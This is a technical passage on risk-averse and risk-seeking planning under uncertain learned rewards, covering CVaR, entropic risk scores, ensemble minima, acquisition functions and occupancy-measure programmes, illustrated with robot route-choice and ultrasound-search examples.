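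CVaR can also be computed as an ordinary mean under altered probabilities. Rigter and colleagues describe an adversary who may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, provided the probabilities still sum to one. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the chance that the moss is protected from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers the mean from 1.2 to 0.4. At α = 0.05, the limit is a factor of 20, but a factor of 10 is enough to make it certain that the moss is protected.

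A simpler way to be cautious is to draw several reward functions from the posterior, or train several reward models, and use the lowest value any of them gives. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) points out that, for Gaussian values, this minimum averages the mean minus a multiple of σ. The paper applies this to an ensemble of estimated returns, but the arithmetic is the same for rewards. The multiple is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On average, then, two draws are enough to move the robot from B to A. About a dozen draws match the 5th percentile, and about thirty match CVaR at 5%.

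The number of draws thus acts as a risk weight, although people usually choose it to limit computation. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) shows, without assuming a Gaussian distribution, that the expected minimum of $N$ independent draws never rises as $N$ grows and is at most $(N-1)\sigma/\sqrt{2N-1}$ below the mean. For ten draws, that limit is 2.06σ, while the actual gap for a Gaussian is 1.54σ.

| Score | Equivalent k | A | B | C | Choice |
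|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 | B |
| Expected minimum of ten draws | −1.54 | 0.85 | 0.28 | −1.61 | A |
| 5th percentile | −1.645 | 0.84 | 0.21 | −1.77 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | −2.06 | 0.79 | −0.04 | −2.39 | A |
| 95th percentile | +1.645 | 1.16 | 2.19 | 3.17 | C |

When the posterior is Gaussian, switching between a percentile, CVaR and the minimum only changes $k$. The formulas differ by more than $k$ when the posterior has an uneven or heavy tail.

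It may be easier to name an unacceptable reward than a tail fraction. Norton and colleagues use the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the inverse of CVaR. For rewards, it is the fraction of cases, counted from the worst up, whose average equals a given threshold. The planner picks the option with the smallest fraction. With a threshold of 0.5, the fraction is about 30% for B, 94% for C, and less than one in a million for A.

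If every option's distribution has the same shape, this rule picks the option with the largest $(\mu - x)/\sigma$, where $x$ is the threshold. Norton and colleagues found that the best choice for a fixed threshold is therefore the same under normal, logistic, Laplace and several other distributions. The best choice for a fixed CVaR fraction can change with the distribution, because the multipliers differ.

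### The exponential score

Uncertainty penalties for language models often use the variance, σ², instead of the standard deviation, σ. Hahami and colleagues derive such a penalty from the objective that people already use to train these models, which is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the KL coefficient τ sets how strongly the objective penalises that departure. If the reward $r(y)$ of every text $y$ is known, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model.

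When the reward is uncertain, some single number $\tilde r$ has to take the place of $r$. Hahami and colleagues derive two candidates.

The optimistic one comes from treating control as a problem of inference. Imagine an event $O$, meaning "this text is optimal", which has probability $e^{r/\tau}$ if the reward is $r$. Rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is zero, which keeps the probability at or below one. Averaging over the posterior gives

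$$P(O \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]$$

Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, then gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\tau}]$. This has the same form as the policy for a known reward if

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]$$

The exponential gives high possible rewards more weight than low ones, so this score is never below the mean. A Gaussian has no highest value, so the probability interpretation is only informal in that case, but the formula still works.

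The pessimistic candidate comes from an adversary who replaces the posterior $p$ with another distribution $Q$ in order to make the expected reward low. The adversary pays τ times the KL divergence between the two:

$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \tau\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, with the constraint that $Q$ sums to one, gives $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}$. The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards, and does so more strongly when τ is small. Substituting $Q^*$ back in makes the expected-reward terms cancel, which leaves

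$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

This is the entropic risk measure, long used in finance and control. Like CVaR, it is a mean taken under probabilities that an adversary has distorted, but it penalizes each distortion instead of setting a fixed cap.

Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic score follows from uncertainty about the reward alone. The training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same objective with the mean reward, just as in the theorem about expected return. The optimistic score exceeds the mean because its derivation treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as a probability of being optimal and averages it before taking the logarithm. Someone who doesn't think of rewards as log-probabilities has little reason to accept that step. The pessimistic score comes from a decision to guard against an adversary, and the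 size of the adversary's penalty is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the KL coefficient "for simplicity" and say that the two need not be equal.

For a Gaussian posterior, $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{tr}] = \mu t + \sigma^2t^2/2$. Putting in $t = \pm 1/\tau$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

The robot switches from B to A under the pessimistic score once τ falls below about 0.88, and from B to C under the optimistic score once τ falls below about 1.89. Unlike a penalty with a fixed $k$, the pessimistic score's penalty is a multiple of σ that grows with σ. At τ = 1, it corresponds to $k = -0.05$ for A, −0.30 for B and −0.75 for C. A variance penalty therefore reduces the score relatively little when uncertainty is small and much more when it is large.

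The entropic score also depends on the units of reward. With τ = 1, the pessimistic scores of A and B are 0.995 and 1.02, so B ranks slightly higher. If every reward is multiplied by ten and τ stays the same, the scores become 9.5 and −6, and A ranks far higher. The score $\mu + k\sigma$ doesn't have this problem, since μ and σ are in the same units. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the entropic measure, unlike CVaR, isn't a coherent risk measure. Coherence is a set of conditions from finance, one of which is that multiplying all outcomes by ten should multiply the measure by ten. The entropic measure meets that condition only if τ is also multiplied by ten.

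The exact formula avoids the odd result of the earlier example, in which a penalty on σ rejected a route that could never do worse than the certain alternative. At τ = 1 it values that route at 1.11, above the alternative's certain 1. The Gaussian version values the route at −2.5 and so still rejects it.

### Where the Gaussian formula breaks down

Three ensemble rules that Coste and others proposed turn out to be special cases of the pessimistic score. As τ grows without limit, any distortion becomes too expensive for the adversary and the score approaches the mean of the members. As τ shrinks towards zero, distortion becomes free and the score approaches the lowest member. Subtracting a multiple λ of the variance is exactly right for a Gaussian posterior if λ = 1/(2τ). For other posteriors, it keeps only the start of a longer series:

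$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\tau^2} - \frac{\kappa_4}{24\tau^3} + \dots$$

Here $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, which is negative when the long tail is on the low side, and $\kappa_4$ measures how heavy the tails are. Each further term has a higher power of τ in the denominator, so the Gaussian formula is a good approximation when τ is large and can be badly wrong when τ is small.

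Hahami and colleagues give the example of an ensemble of ten reward models, in which eight rate a suspect response highly and two flag it. If the eight each score it 1 and the two each score it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the sample variance is 0.71.

| τ | Exact pessimistic score | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

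At τ = 0.2, the adversary puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the two models that flagged the response, which lowers the expected reward to almost exactly −1. The exact score is −0.68 because concentrating the probability on a fifth of the ensemble adds a penalty of $0.2 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.32$. The Gaussian formula gives −1.18, which is lower than any member's score. (Dividing the squared deviations by ten instead of nine gives exactly −1.) At τ = 1, the Gaussian formula is not cautious enough because it leaves out the long lower tail.

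The optimistic formulas differ even more at τ = 0.2. The exact score is 0.96, since eight of the ten members already give the highest score and optimism can raise the result only a little. The Gaussian formula gives 2.38, more than twice the highest score from any member.

A score below the worst member's can be reasonable if the ten models are samples from a wide posterior, which may well contain lower values than any of them. But we need some reason to believe the posterior extends that low, and the two tight clusters in this example don't look like samples from a Gaussian.

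Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles, because even the variance is estimated poorly from three to ten members, and $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ are estimated worse. With so few members, a single low member can also determine the exact formula's score at small τ, and on average that score is too high. For example, if a fifth of all plausible reward models would flag a response, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none of them. All five members then give the response a score of 1, and no formula can detect the missing warning from those scores. The exact formula, the variance penalty and the minimum all give the response 1 as well.

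For posteriors with very heavy tails, the average of $e^{-r/\tau}$ may be unstable or even infinite. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR in such cases.

### Random outcomes and uncertain rewards

The exponential score is also the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function. This is the sure reward that an agent with that utility would accept in exchange for the gamble. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the utility $U(x) = e^{\eta x}/\eta$, where a negative η makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. With $\eta = -1/\tau$, it ranks options exactly as the pessimistic score does. (They write β for η. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* also writes β, but there a positive value means risk aversion.)

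Eriksson and Dimitrakakis show that it matters where the utility goes. Let $M$ be one of the possible decision problems, with its own transitions and rewards, and let $G$ be the return. The utility can apply to each return that might occur, or to the expected return under each possible $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathbb{E}[U(G)\mid M]\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_M\big[U(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M])\big]$$

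A robot can cross a park on gravel or over a meadow. On gravel, it knows the reward function, but a wheel may slip, so each crossing returns 2 or 0 with equal probability. On the meadow, the wheels never slip, but the robot doesn't know whether people mind it crossing there. Its posterior gives equal probability to two reward functions, one under which every meadow crossing returns 2 and one under which every crossing returns 0. With η = −1, applying the utility to each return gives both routes a certainty equivalent of 0.57. Applying it instead to the expected return under each reward function raises the certainty equivalent of gravel to 1 and leaves the meadow's at 0.57.

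Only the second objective singles out epistemic uncertainty. The first depends on the total spread of returns, whatever the source, so it penalises the meadow, which involves no randomness, as much as the gravel. This contradicts Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's description of the first objective as sensitive only to randomness in the environment.

Rigter and colleagues also use CVaR this way. They apply it to the total return of an agent that doesn't know its environment, and prove that the resulting policy is averse to both kinds of uncertainty. In their example, an automated taxi doesn't know the traffic conditions at the start of the day, and the timing of traffic lights stays random however much the taxi learns. A passenger who arrives very late is unhappy whichever the cause, so it makes sense to account for both.

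The case for separating them is stronger for a learned reward. Over a hundred crossings, the slips on gravel largely average out, and the total return is about 100, give or take 10. A mistake about the meadow doesn't average out if the robot never gets feedback, so the total is either 0 or 200. Applying the risk measure to the combined spread of returns from a single crossing would make the robot avoid harmless randomness as much as a possible error in its reward. In an earlier version of their paper, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) also define an epistemic CVaR, which averages the expected return over the worst fraction of possible models. When that fraction is 50%, the epistemic CVaR is 1 for the gravel and 0 for the meadow.

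Their experiments give this distinction some support. One test problem in the 2020 paper is Chain, where an agent moves along a row of states towards a large reward at the end and sometimes falls back to the start. When the agent could learn a single fixed version of the problem, all the methods found the same good behaviour. When each episode began in a randomly drawn version and the agent wasn't told which, only the method with epistemic utility found a good risk-averse policy. These tests included uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards, so they don't directly test caution about a learned reward.

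The results of the 2019 experiments are less clear. In a grid world averaged over about 100 runs, bolder settings led to more regret, but the cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, η = −0.001 produced an overly cautious policy, while −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like ordinary training. The theory predicts the reverse, since the value nearest zero should be the closest to neutral. The training method may explain this, because it estimates gradients from sampled returns, and Eriksson and Dimitrakakis list high variance among its drawbacks.

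### Rules for gathering data

Other well-known acquisition functions in Bayesian optimisation, such as expected improvement, Thompson sampling and information gain, also favour uncertain options. They are rules for deciding what to measure next. Like the bonus in the upper confidence bound, they make sense because a later decision will use the measurement.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which an option beats the best value found so far, $b$, with any shortfall counted as zero:

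$$\text{EI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r - b,\,0)\big]$$

With $b = 1$, the rule gives 0.04 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.46 for C. C scores highest even though it has a 58% chance of being worth less than 1. Ignoring the losses is reasonable in a search, because someone who measures C and finds it bad can go back to the best option found so far. The rule is risk-neutral about that final choice. A robot can't ignore the losses when it makes a crossing, because it can't undo the result.

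With Thompson sampling, the robot draws one reward function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. If the three routes' rewards are independent, the robot takes B a little under half the time, C about a third of the time and A about a fifth. The robot has no steady preference between safe and uncertain routes, since two draws from the same posterior can lead to opposite choices. Over many rounds with feedback, this variety helps because the robot keeps testing every route that might still be the best.

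Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about some chosen quantity. Bıyık and colleagues used it to choose questions to ask people, where asking takes little effort and including a bad option does no harm. If the chosen quantity is the reward of the route itself, the score doesn't depend on the size of that reward. A robot that used information gain to choose routes would cross a flower bed that everyone agrees is off limits, as long as it was unsure how much people would mind.

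## How is a policy planned against an acquisition function?

Burke and colleagues briefly raised the idea of planning on an acquisition function while introducing a way to learn rewards from people who are still searching for something. For example, an ultrasound operator looking for a tumour moves the probe around, presses through air pockets and often loses a good image before finding a better one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in robotics, works poorly on such demonstrations because it assumes that the probability of a route grows exponentially with its total reward. States that appear often in the demonstrations therefore look valuable, even if the operator was only passing through them.

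Their alternative, probabilistic temporal ranking, fits a GP reward to pairs of moments from a demonstration, treating the later moment in each pair as preferred. The sigmoid comparison model allows some chance that the lower-reward moment is preferred, so the inferred reward can fall partway through a demonstration, for instance where the operator lost the image.

### Grid worlds solved with the mean reward

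Burke and colleagues began with small grid worlds in which the reward was highest at a hidden target. They generated 100 worlds with different targets, learned a reward from five demonstrations in each, found a policy by value iteration and ran it 100 times. The demonstrator went straight to the target in one version and explored much of the grid first in the other.

| Method of learning the reward | Average return, direct demonstrations | Average return, exploratory demonstrations |
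|---|---|---|
| Temporal ranking with a GP | 9.51 | 7.42 |
| Maximum entropy with a GP | 9.58 | 3.31 |
| Reward assumed to rise steadily over time | 7.39 | 2.77 |

Maximum entropy did just as well when the demonstrator knew the way, but lost two thirds of its return when the demonstrator had to search. Two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations did even worse on these exploratory demonstrations. T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked by quality, averaged 0.42, and D-REX, which creates its own ranking by adding noise to behaviour, averaged 0.49. T-REX had little information to learn from, since it received only five demonstrations, ranked only by length.

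All these policies were chosen to maximise the mean reward, without using the posterior's uncertainty. The gap between 7.42 and 3.31 is therefore evidence for temporal ranking as a way of learning rewards, but it doesn't show whether risk-averse or risk-seeking planning helps.

The suggestion about risk arose because temporal ranking gives unvisited states neutral rewards. Suppose the early part of a demonstration has a mean reward of −0.5 and a σ of 0.3, while unvisited states have a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. A planner that uses only the mean would enter unvisited states instead of following the start of the demonstration. With a risk weight on σ below about −0.71, it would choose the demonstrated states. Burke and colleagues had this effect in mind, but they discuss the idea in only a few sentences and report no experiment with it.

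Anyone running that experiment would first need to check the size of σ. The model treats each sampled pair of moments as separate evidence, although thousands of pairs may come from the same demonstration. Sampling more pairs from the same ten scans therefore tends to shrink σ, even without new demonstrations.

The σ also depends on the assumption that later moments tend to be better, which is false for many tasks. Burke and colleagues tested a neural version of their method, which has no σ, on standard control problems. On swinging up a two-link pendulum, the learned reward led to an average return of −82, close to the expert's −74. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to keep hopping forward, it led to 183 against the expert's 3,437. One hop is about as good as the next, so the order of events carries hardly any information about the reward, and a GP fitted to the same comparisons could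 predict the wrong reward with a small σ.

### The ultrasound robot and its sign

In the main experiment, people guided a robot arm by hand through ten searches for a lump of Blu Tack, about 30 mm by 20 mm, hidden in a plastic container of ultrasound gel. Burke and colleagues learned a reward for ultrasound images from these demonstrations, then let the robot search by itself using a confidence-bound acquisition function. After each reading, the robot moved to the position with the highest score and updated its estimates.

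The robot ran 15 trials with the temporal-ranking reward and 15 with a maximum-entropy reward. Each trial lasted about five minutes and ended when the robot settled on a position or had taken 350 frames. The final images were rated on a scale fitted to 5,000 human comparisons of images. Temporal ranking averaged 0.254, with a standard deviation of 0.079, and maximum entropy averaged 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.198. The difference is about two and a half standard errors. With the maximum-entropy reward, the robot missed the target more often and tended to capture it off-centre when it did find it.

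The earlier version of the paper, *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020), gives the score as $\mu - \beta\sigma$ but calls it an upper confidence bound and describes it as a way to explore. The later version gives the score as $\mu + \beta\sigma$, with $\beta = 1$.

The sign before σ can determine whether the robot keeps searching. Suppose the GP has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.5, and the first reading is 1. At the measured position, μ is then 0.67 and σ is 0.58. With the plus sign, the score there is 1.24, but it rises to 1.29 about 0.7 length scales away, where μ is a little lower and σ is higher. The robot moves there, takes another reading and continues its search. With the minus sign, the score is 0.09 at the measured position and falls towards −1 far away, so the robot stays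 where it is. It would stay after any first reading above about −0.63, including a mediocre one.

In the reported trials with temporal ranking, the robot explored the search volume before it settled, as expected with a plus sign. The minus sign in the earlier version is therefore probably a misprint, although a minus sign with a negative β would produce the same behaviour.

The experiment still doesn't test risk-seeking about a learned reward. The σ in the score comes from a second GP, which predicts the reward model's output at each probe position. This σ measures the robot's uncertainty about the container, and the score leaves out the reward model's own uncertainty about which images people prefer. Both sets of trials also used the same score and the same weight, so they compare two learned rewards rather than two attitudes to risk.

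### Scoring each state separately

The planner that Burke and colleagues suggested is easy to build. Each state still has a single fixed score, so the only extra work is computing σ, and the best policy needs no randomness.

The result is a policy that maximises

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big[\mu(s) + k\,\sigma(s)\big]$$

where $d(s)$ is the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to $s$. The penalty or bonus for a route is thus $k$ times the sum of the standard deviations along it.

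This additive form also works with other planners. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) uses it when the reward is known but the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state, are uncertain. Its planner samples many action sequences, predicts their consequences with an ensemble of neural networks, and repeatedly samples closer to the best sequences. The score for each sequence includes a bonus proportional to the sum of the epistemic standard deviations over the steps and a penalty proportional to the sum of the aleatoric standard deviations.

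When $k$ is positive, a fixed σ rewards an agent for staying in a state it learns nothing about. Suppose the state has a σ of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and $k = 1$. The agent collects a bonus of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. If it instead observed the reward on each visit, with a noise variance of 0.01, σ would fall to 0.10 after the first observation and the total bonus would be only about 1.4.

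Ling, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Gaussian Process Planning with Lipschitz Continuous Reward Functions*, plan with such updates. Their robot moves between locations and takes a noisy measurement at each, and the planner's state contains every location visited and every measurement taken. They show that $\mu + \beta\sigma$ can serve as the reward at each step, and that the robot explores even with β at zero, because the plan already accounts for how each measurement will improve later choices. A positive β makes it explore more. Because a measurement can take any real value, there are infinitely many possible futures to plan for, so Ling and colleagues compute a policy whose value is within a chosen distance of the optimum.

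### The uncertainty of a whole route

Adding standard deviations gives the right uncertainty for a route only if all the rewards along it are perfectly correlated. For two states, the variance of the total is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where ρ is the correlation between their rewards. If both have a σ of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 2 when ρ is 1, 1.41 when ρ is 0, and 0 when ρ is −1. Over a hundred states with independent rewards, errors largely cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is 10, not 100.

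A GP usually lies in between. For example, a path might consist of a hundred steps in a straight line, each a tenth of a length scale long and far from any data. Under the squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1, neighbouring rewards are almost identical, but rewards at the two ends of the line are practically independent. The total reward has a standard deviation of 48.

This can change which route a cautious robot takes. Suppose one route crosses a hundred small garden plots, each with a different owner. The robot doesn't know how much each owner minds, and learning about one wouldn't help it predict the others. The other route takes a hundred steps across a single lawn with one owner. Every step has a mean reward of 1, with a σ of 0.5 on the plots and 0.3 on the lawn, and there is no discounting.

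| Route | Mean total | Sum of the σ's | σ of the total | Score with per-step risk, k = −1 | Score with whole-route risk, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | 100 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| Lawn | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

A robot that scores each step separately crosses the lawn, which has six times the uncertainty of the plots. The lawn has one owner, so if that owner minds, every step is bad. The plots have several owners, and the strict and relaxed ones mostly balance out.

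The risk weight $k$ also no longer corresponds to a percentile. The 5th percentile of the total reward for the plots is $100 - 1.645\times 5 \approx 92$, but value iteration with $k = -1.645$ gives the route through the plots a value of 18, more than 16 standard deviations below its mean. Dividing $k$ by ten would correct the value for the plots but would penalize uncertainty about the lawn far too little.

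Negative correlations between the rewards of different stretches arise when people judge whole routes. Suppose a route has two stretches whose rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1, and people then give the robot the route's exact total reward. Each stretch's reward is still uncertain, with a σ of 0.71, but the total is not, because if one stretch is worth more than expected, the other must be worth less by the same amount. Scoring each stretch separately would count 1.41 units of uncertainty for this route, and a cautious robot might avoid it even though its total reward is known.

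### Planning for the whole route

One can include the correlations by choosing the occupancy measure directly. Write μ for the vector of mean rewards, Σ for the covariance matrix of the rewards and $d$ for the vector of expected visits. Under a given reward function $R$, the expected return is $d^\top R$. If $R$ has a Gaussian posterior, so does the expected return, with mean $\mu^\top d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d}$. The score of a policy is then

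$$\mu^\top d + k\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma\, d}$$

Random outcomes, such as a wheel slipping, affect this score only through the expected number of visits, so the second term measures epistemic uncertainty alone.

Value iteration can't maximise this score, because the uncertainty that a state adds depends on the rest of the route. The standard deviation of the return can be written as

$$\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\, d} = \sum_s d(s)\,\sigma(s)\,\rho(s)$$

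where $\rho(s)$ is the correlation between the reward at $s$ and the return of the whole policy. On the hundred plots, each ρ is 0.1, which reduces the sum from 50 to 5. Scoring each state separately amounts to setting every ρ to 1. The true values change whenever the policy does, so no fixed list of rewards can represent them.

Instead of values, the planner can solve for the visits themselves. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, so that $d(s)$ is its sum over actions. Besides being non-negative, these numbers have to satisfy one equation for each state:

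$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,d(s,a)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The equation requires visits to $s'$ to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The solution $d$ gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'} d(s,a')$.

The visits that satisfy these equations form a convex set, so any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the same property for problems with a fixed number of steps, where each occupancy measure again corresponds to some policy. With $k = 0$ the score is linear in $d$, so the planner solves an ordinary linear programme.

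### Caution can call for a random choice

When $k$ is negative, the planner can introduce an extra variable $t$, require that $\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d} \le t$, and maximise $\mu^\top d + kt$. This is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that commercial solvers handle efficiently.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, looked for the policy with the highest return $y$ such that the true expected return is at least $y$ with a chosen probability. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write out the programme for Gaussian rewards. For a probability of 95%, it maximises the score above with $k = -1.645$, so the percentile now applies to the whole return. However, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the same problem is NP-hard for general reward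 distributions, so probably no algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

The best cautious policy may have to choose at random. In the earlier example, route A has a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 0.1, and route B has a mean of 1.2 and a σ of 0.6. At $k = -0.4$, each scores 0.96. If their rewards are independent, a policy that takes B with a probability of 26% and A otherwise has a mean of 1.052 and a standard deviation of 0.173, so it scores 0.983. Mixing the routes raises the score for the same reason that an investor benefits from holding two stocks instead of one.

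The gain is real if the robot makes many crossings, because it then splits them between the two routes. The argument is much weaker for a robot that crosses only once. Suppose the rewards of two routes are independent Gaussians, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them lowers the standard deviation in the formula to 0.71, because the formula uses the expected return before the toss. But the robot still takes only one route, and its reward has the same distribution as it would without the toss.

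Requiring a deterministic policy removes this oddity but makes the problem harder, because the planner must decide yes or no on every action in every state. Ruan and colleagues formulate the problem as a mixed-integer second-order cone programme and show that this version can also account for uncertain transitions.

They also consider a planner that allows for error in its posterior. It guards against every reward distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the estimated one, where the distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the planner maximises the worst expected return over these distributions, its objective is the ordinary expected return minus the chosen distance times a norm of the visits. With the Euclidean norm and a distance of θ, this equals the whole-route score with $k=-1$ for a posterior in which all rewards are independent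 with a standard deviation of θ. The robot therefore spreads its visits out, even where the estimated distribution gives it no reason to. If the planner maximises the worst-case percentile instead, and the estimated distribution is Gaussian or has a similar shape, the problem becomes the ordinary percentile problem at an adjusted level, which amounts to using a more negative $k$.

Planning to avoid random variation in the return can be harder than planning to avoid errors in the learned reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding the policy with the highest mean return under a limit on the return's variance is NP-hard in some cases, and that remembering past events can improve a policy. The variance depends on how visits occur together in a single run, which can't be determined from the expected number of visits. This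 problem doesn't arise with Gaussian uncertainty about the reward, because the score then depends on the policy only through its expected visits.

The main computational burden is the covariance matrix, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 states. If the reward is a linear function of a short list of features, planning requires only the expected total of each feature and the covariance of the weights. For 20 features, that covariance matrix has 400 entries, however many states there are.

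### Boldness needs no randomness but is harder to optimise

When $k$ is positive, the square root favors concentration over diversification. Route C from the earlier example has a mean of 0.7 and a σ of 1.5. At $k = 0.56$, routes B and C both score about 1.53, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores only 1.40 if their rewards are independent.

For a risk-seeking agent, the score is a convex function of the visits, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible visits. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so the agent never needs to randomise. The best corner is hard to find because there are so many, and a policy that beats its neighbours may still be far from the best overall. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves in each cell has $4^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{60}$. Ruan and colleagues' related model of an optimistic planner likewise leads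 to a reverse conic programme, in which the curved term has the wrong sign for the usual convex methods.

A planner can search for a good policy by repeating ordinary planning. It starts from some policy, computes $\rho(s)$ for every state, runs value iteration with $\mu(s) + k\sigma(s)\rho(s)$ as the reward, and repeats with the new policy. For positive $k$, the whole-route score never falls from one round to the next, because a convex function lies above its tangents.

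But the search can get stuck on a worse policy. At $k = 1$, C scores 2.2 and B scores 1.8. If the planner starts with B, it gives C no bonus for uncertainty, because C's reward has no correlation with B's. It therefore values C at 0.7 and stays with B. If it starts with an even mixture of the two, it values C at 2.09 and B at 1.42, and moves to C. So it makes sense to run the search from several starting policies, one of which could be the policy that value iteration finds when it scores each state separately.

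### The worst case per step or per route

Planners that work with samples from the posterior face the same choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a set of possible reward functions and had their robot plan for the worst of them, in two ways. It could add up the reward of a whole route under each sampled function and take the lowest total, or it could take the lowest reward at each step and then add these up:

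$$\min_i \sum_t r_i(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \min_i r_i(s_t)$$

The per-step worst case is never higher than the per-route worst case, because it can use a different reward function at each step. Suppose one sampled function gives moss −1 and bark chippings +1, and another gives moss +1 and bark chippings −1. A route with one step on each totals 0 under both functions, so its per-route worst case is 0. Its per-step worst case is −2, because the lowest reward at each step is −1.

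The per-step minimum leaves an ordinary planning problem, since each state again has a single number. The per-route minimum doesn't, because the worst function for a state depends on the rest of the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to linear programming as a way to solve it. (Averaging over the worst few functions, as CVaR does, also leads to a linear programme.)

In the comparison they made to choose a planning method for their lava experiment, the per-step version was substantially more robust than the per-route version, even though the per-route version respects the correlations between rewards. They suspect this was because they had a limited number of samples. The per-step version can rely on a different sampled function to show how bad each type of terrain could be, while the per-route version needs a single function that shows this for every type at once.

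Suppose a robot may meet three unfamiliar terrains, all harmful, and has ten sampled reward functions. Each sample has a 20% chance of recognising the harm in any one terrain, independently of the others. The per-step rule needs every terrain to be recognised as harmful by at least one sample, which happens with a probability of 71%. The probability that at least one sample recognises all three is under 8%. The difference between the rules matters mainly for routes that cross several unfamiliar terrains. If a route crosses only one, a single sample that recognises the harm is enough under either rule, unless that sample overrates the rest of the route enough to offset the harm.

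The per-step robot may have done better simply because it was more cautious, in a test where the unfamiliar terrain was always lava, which is a simpler explanation that the comparison can't rule out. For Gaussian rewards, the minimum of ten samples averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, whether the robot takes it at each step or over the whole route, but the per-step robot then adds up the reductions from every step. On the hundred garden plots, the per-step minimum would subtract about 77 from the mean total, and the per-route minimum about 8. To separate the two explanations, one would have to give the per-route robot many more samples, or adjust both robots until they were equally cautious about a single step.

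## Why does the zero point of the reward matter?

A risk-neutral planner chooses based only on the differences between rewards. It makes the same choice whether two actions have rewards of 10 and 6 or 1,010 and 1,006. A risk-averse planner also responds to uncertainty about the level of the rewards, so its choice can depend on the zero point of each candidate reward function.

Suppose a robot chooses between actions a and b, and its posterior contains two equally likely reward functions. Under the first, a is worth 10 and b is worth 6. Under the second, a is worth 0 and b is worth 1. Adding a constant to both rewards under one function doesn't change which action that function favours, or by how much. We can therefore shift each function so that either a or b is worth zero under both.

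| Zero point | a, b under function 1 | a, b under function 2 | Worst case for a | Worst case for b | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10, 6 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | b |
| a set to zero | 0, −4 | 0, 1 | 0 | −4 | a |
| b set to zero | 4, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 | 0 | b |

The mean reward of a is 1.5 higher than that of b in every row, but whichever action we set to zero has the better worst case. The score $\mu + k\sigma$ has the same problem. With b at zero, a has a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 2.5, so a robot with $k$ below −0.6 chooses b. With a at zero, the robot chooses a for every negative $k$. A positive $k$ instead favours the action that isn't at zero.

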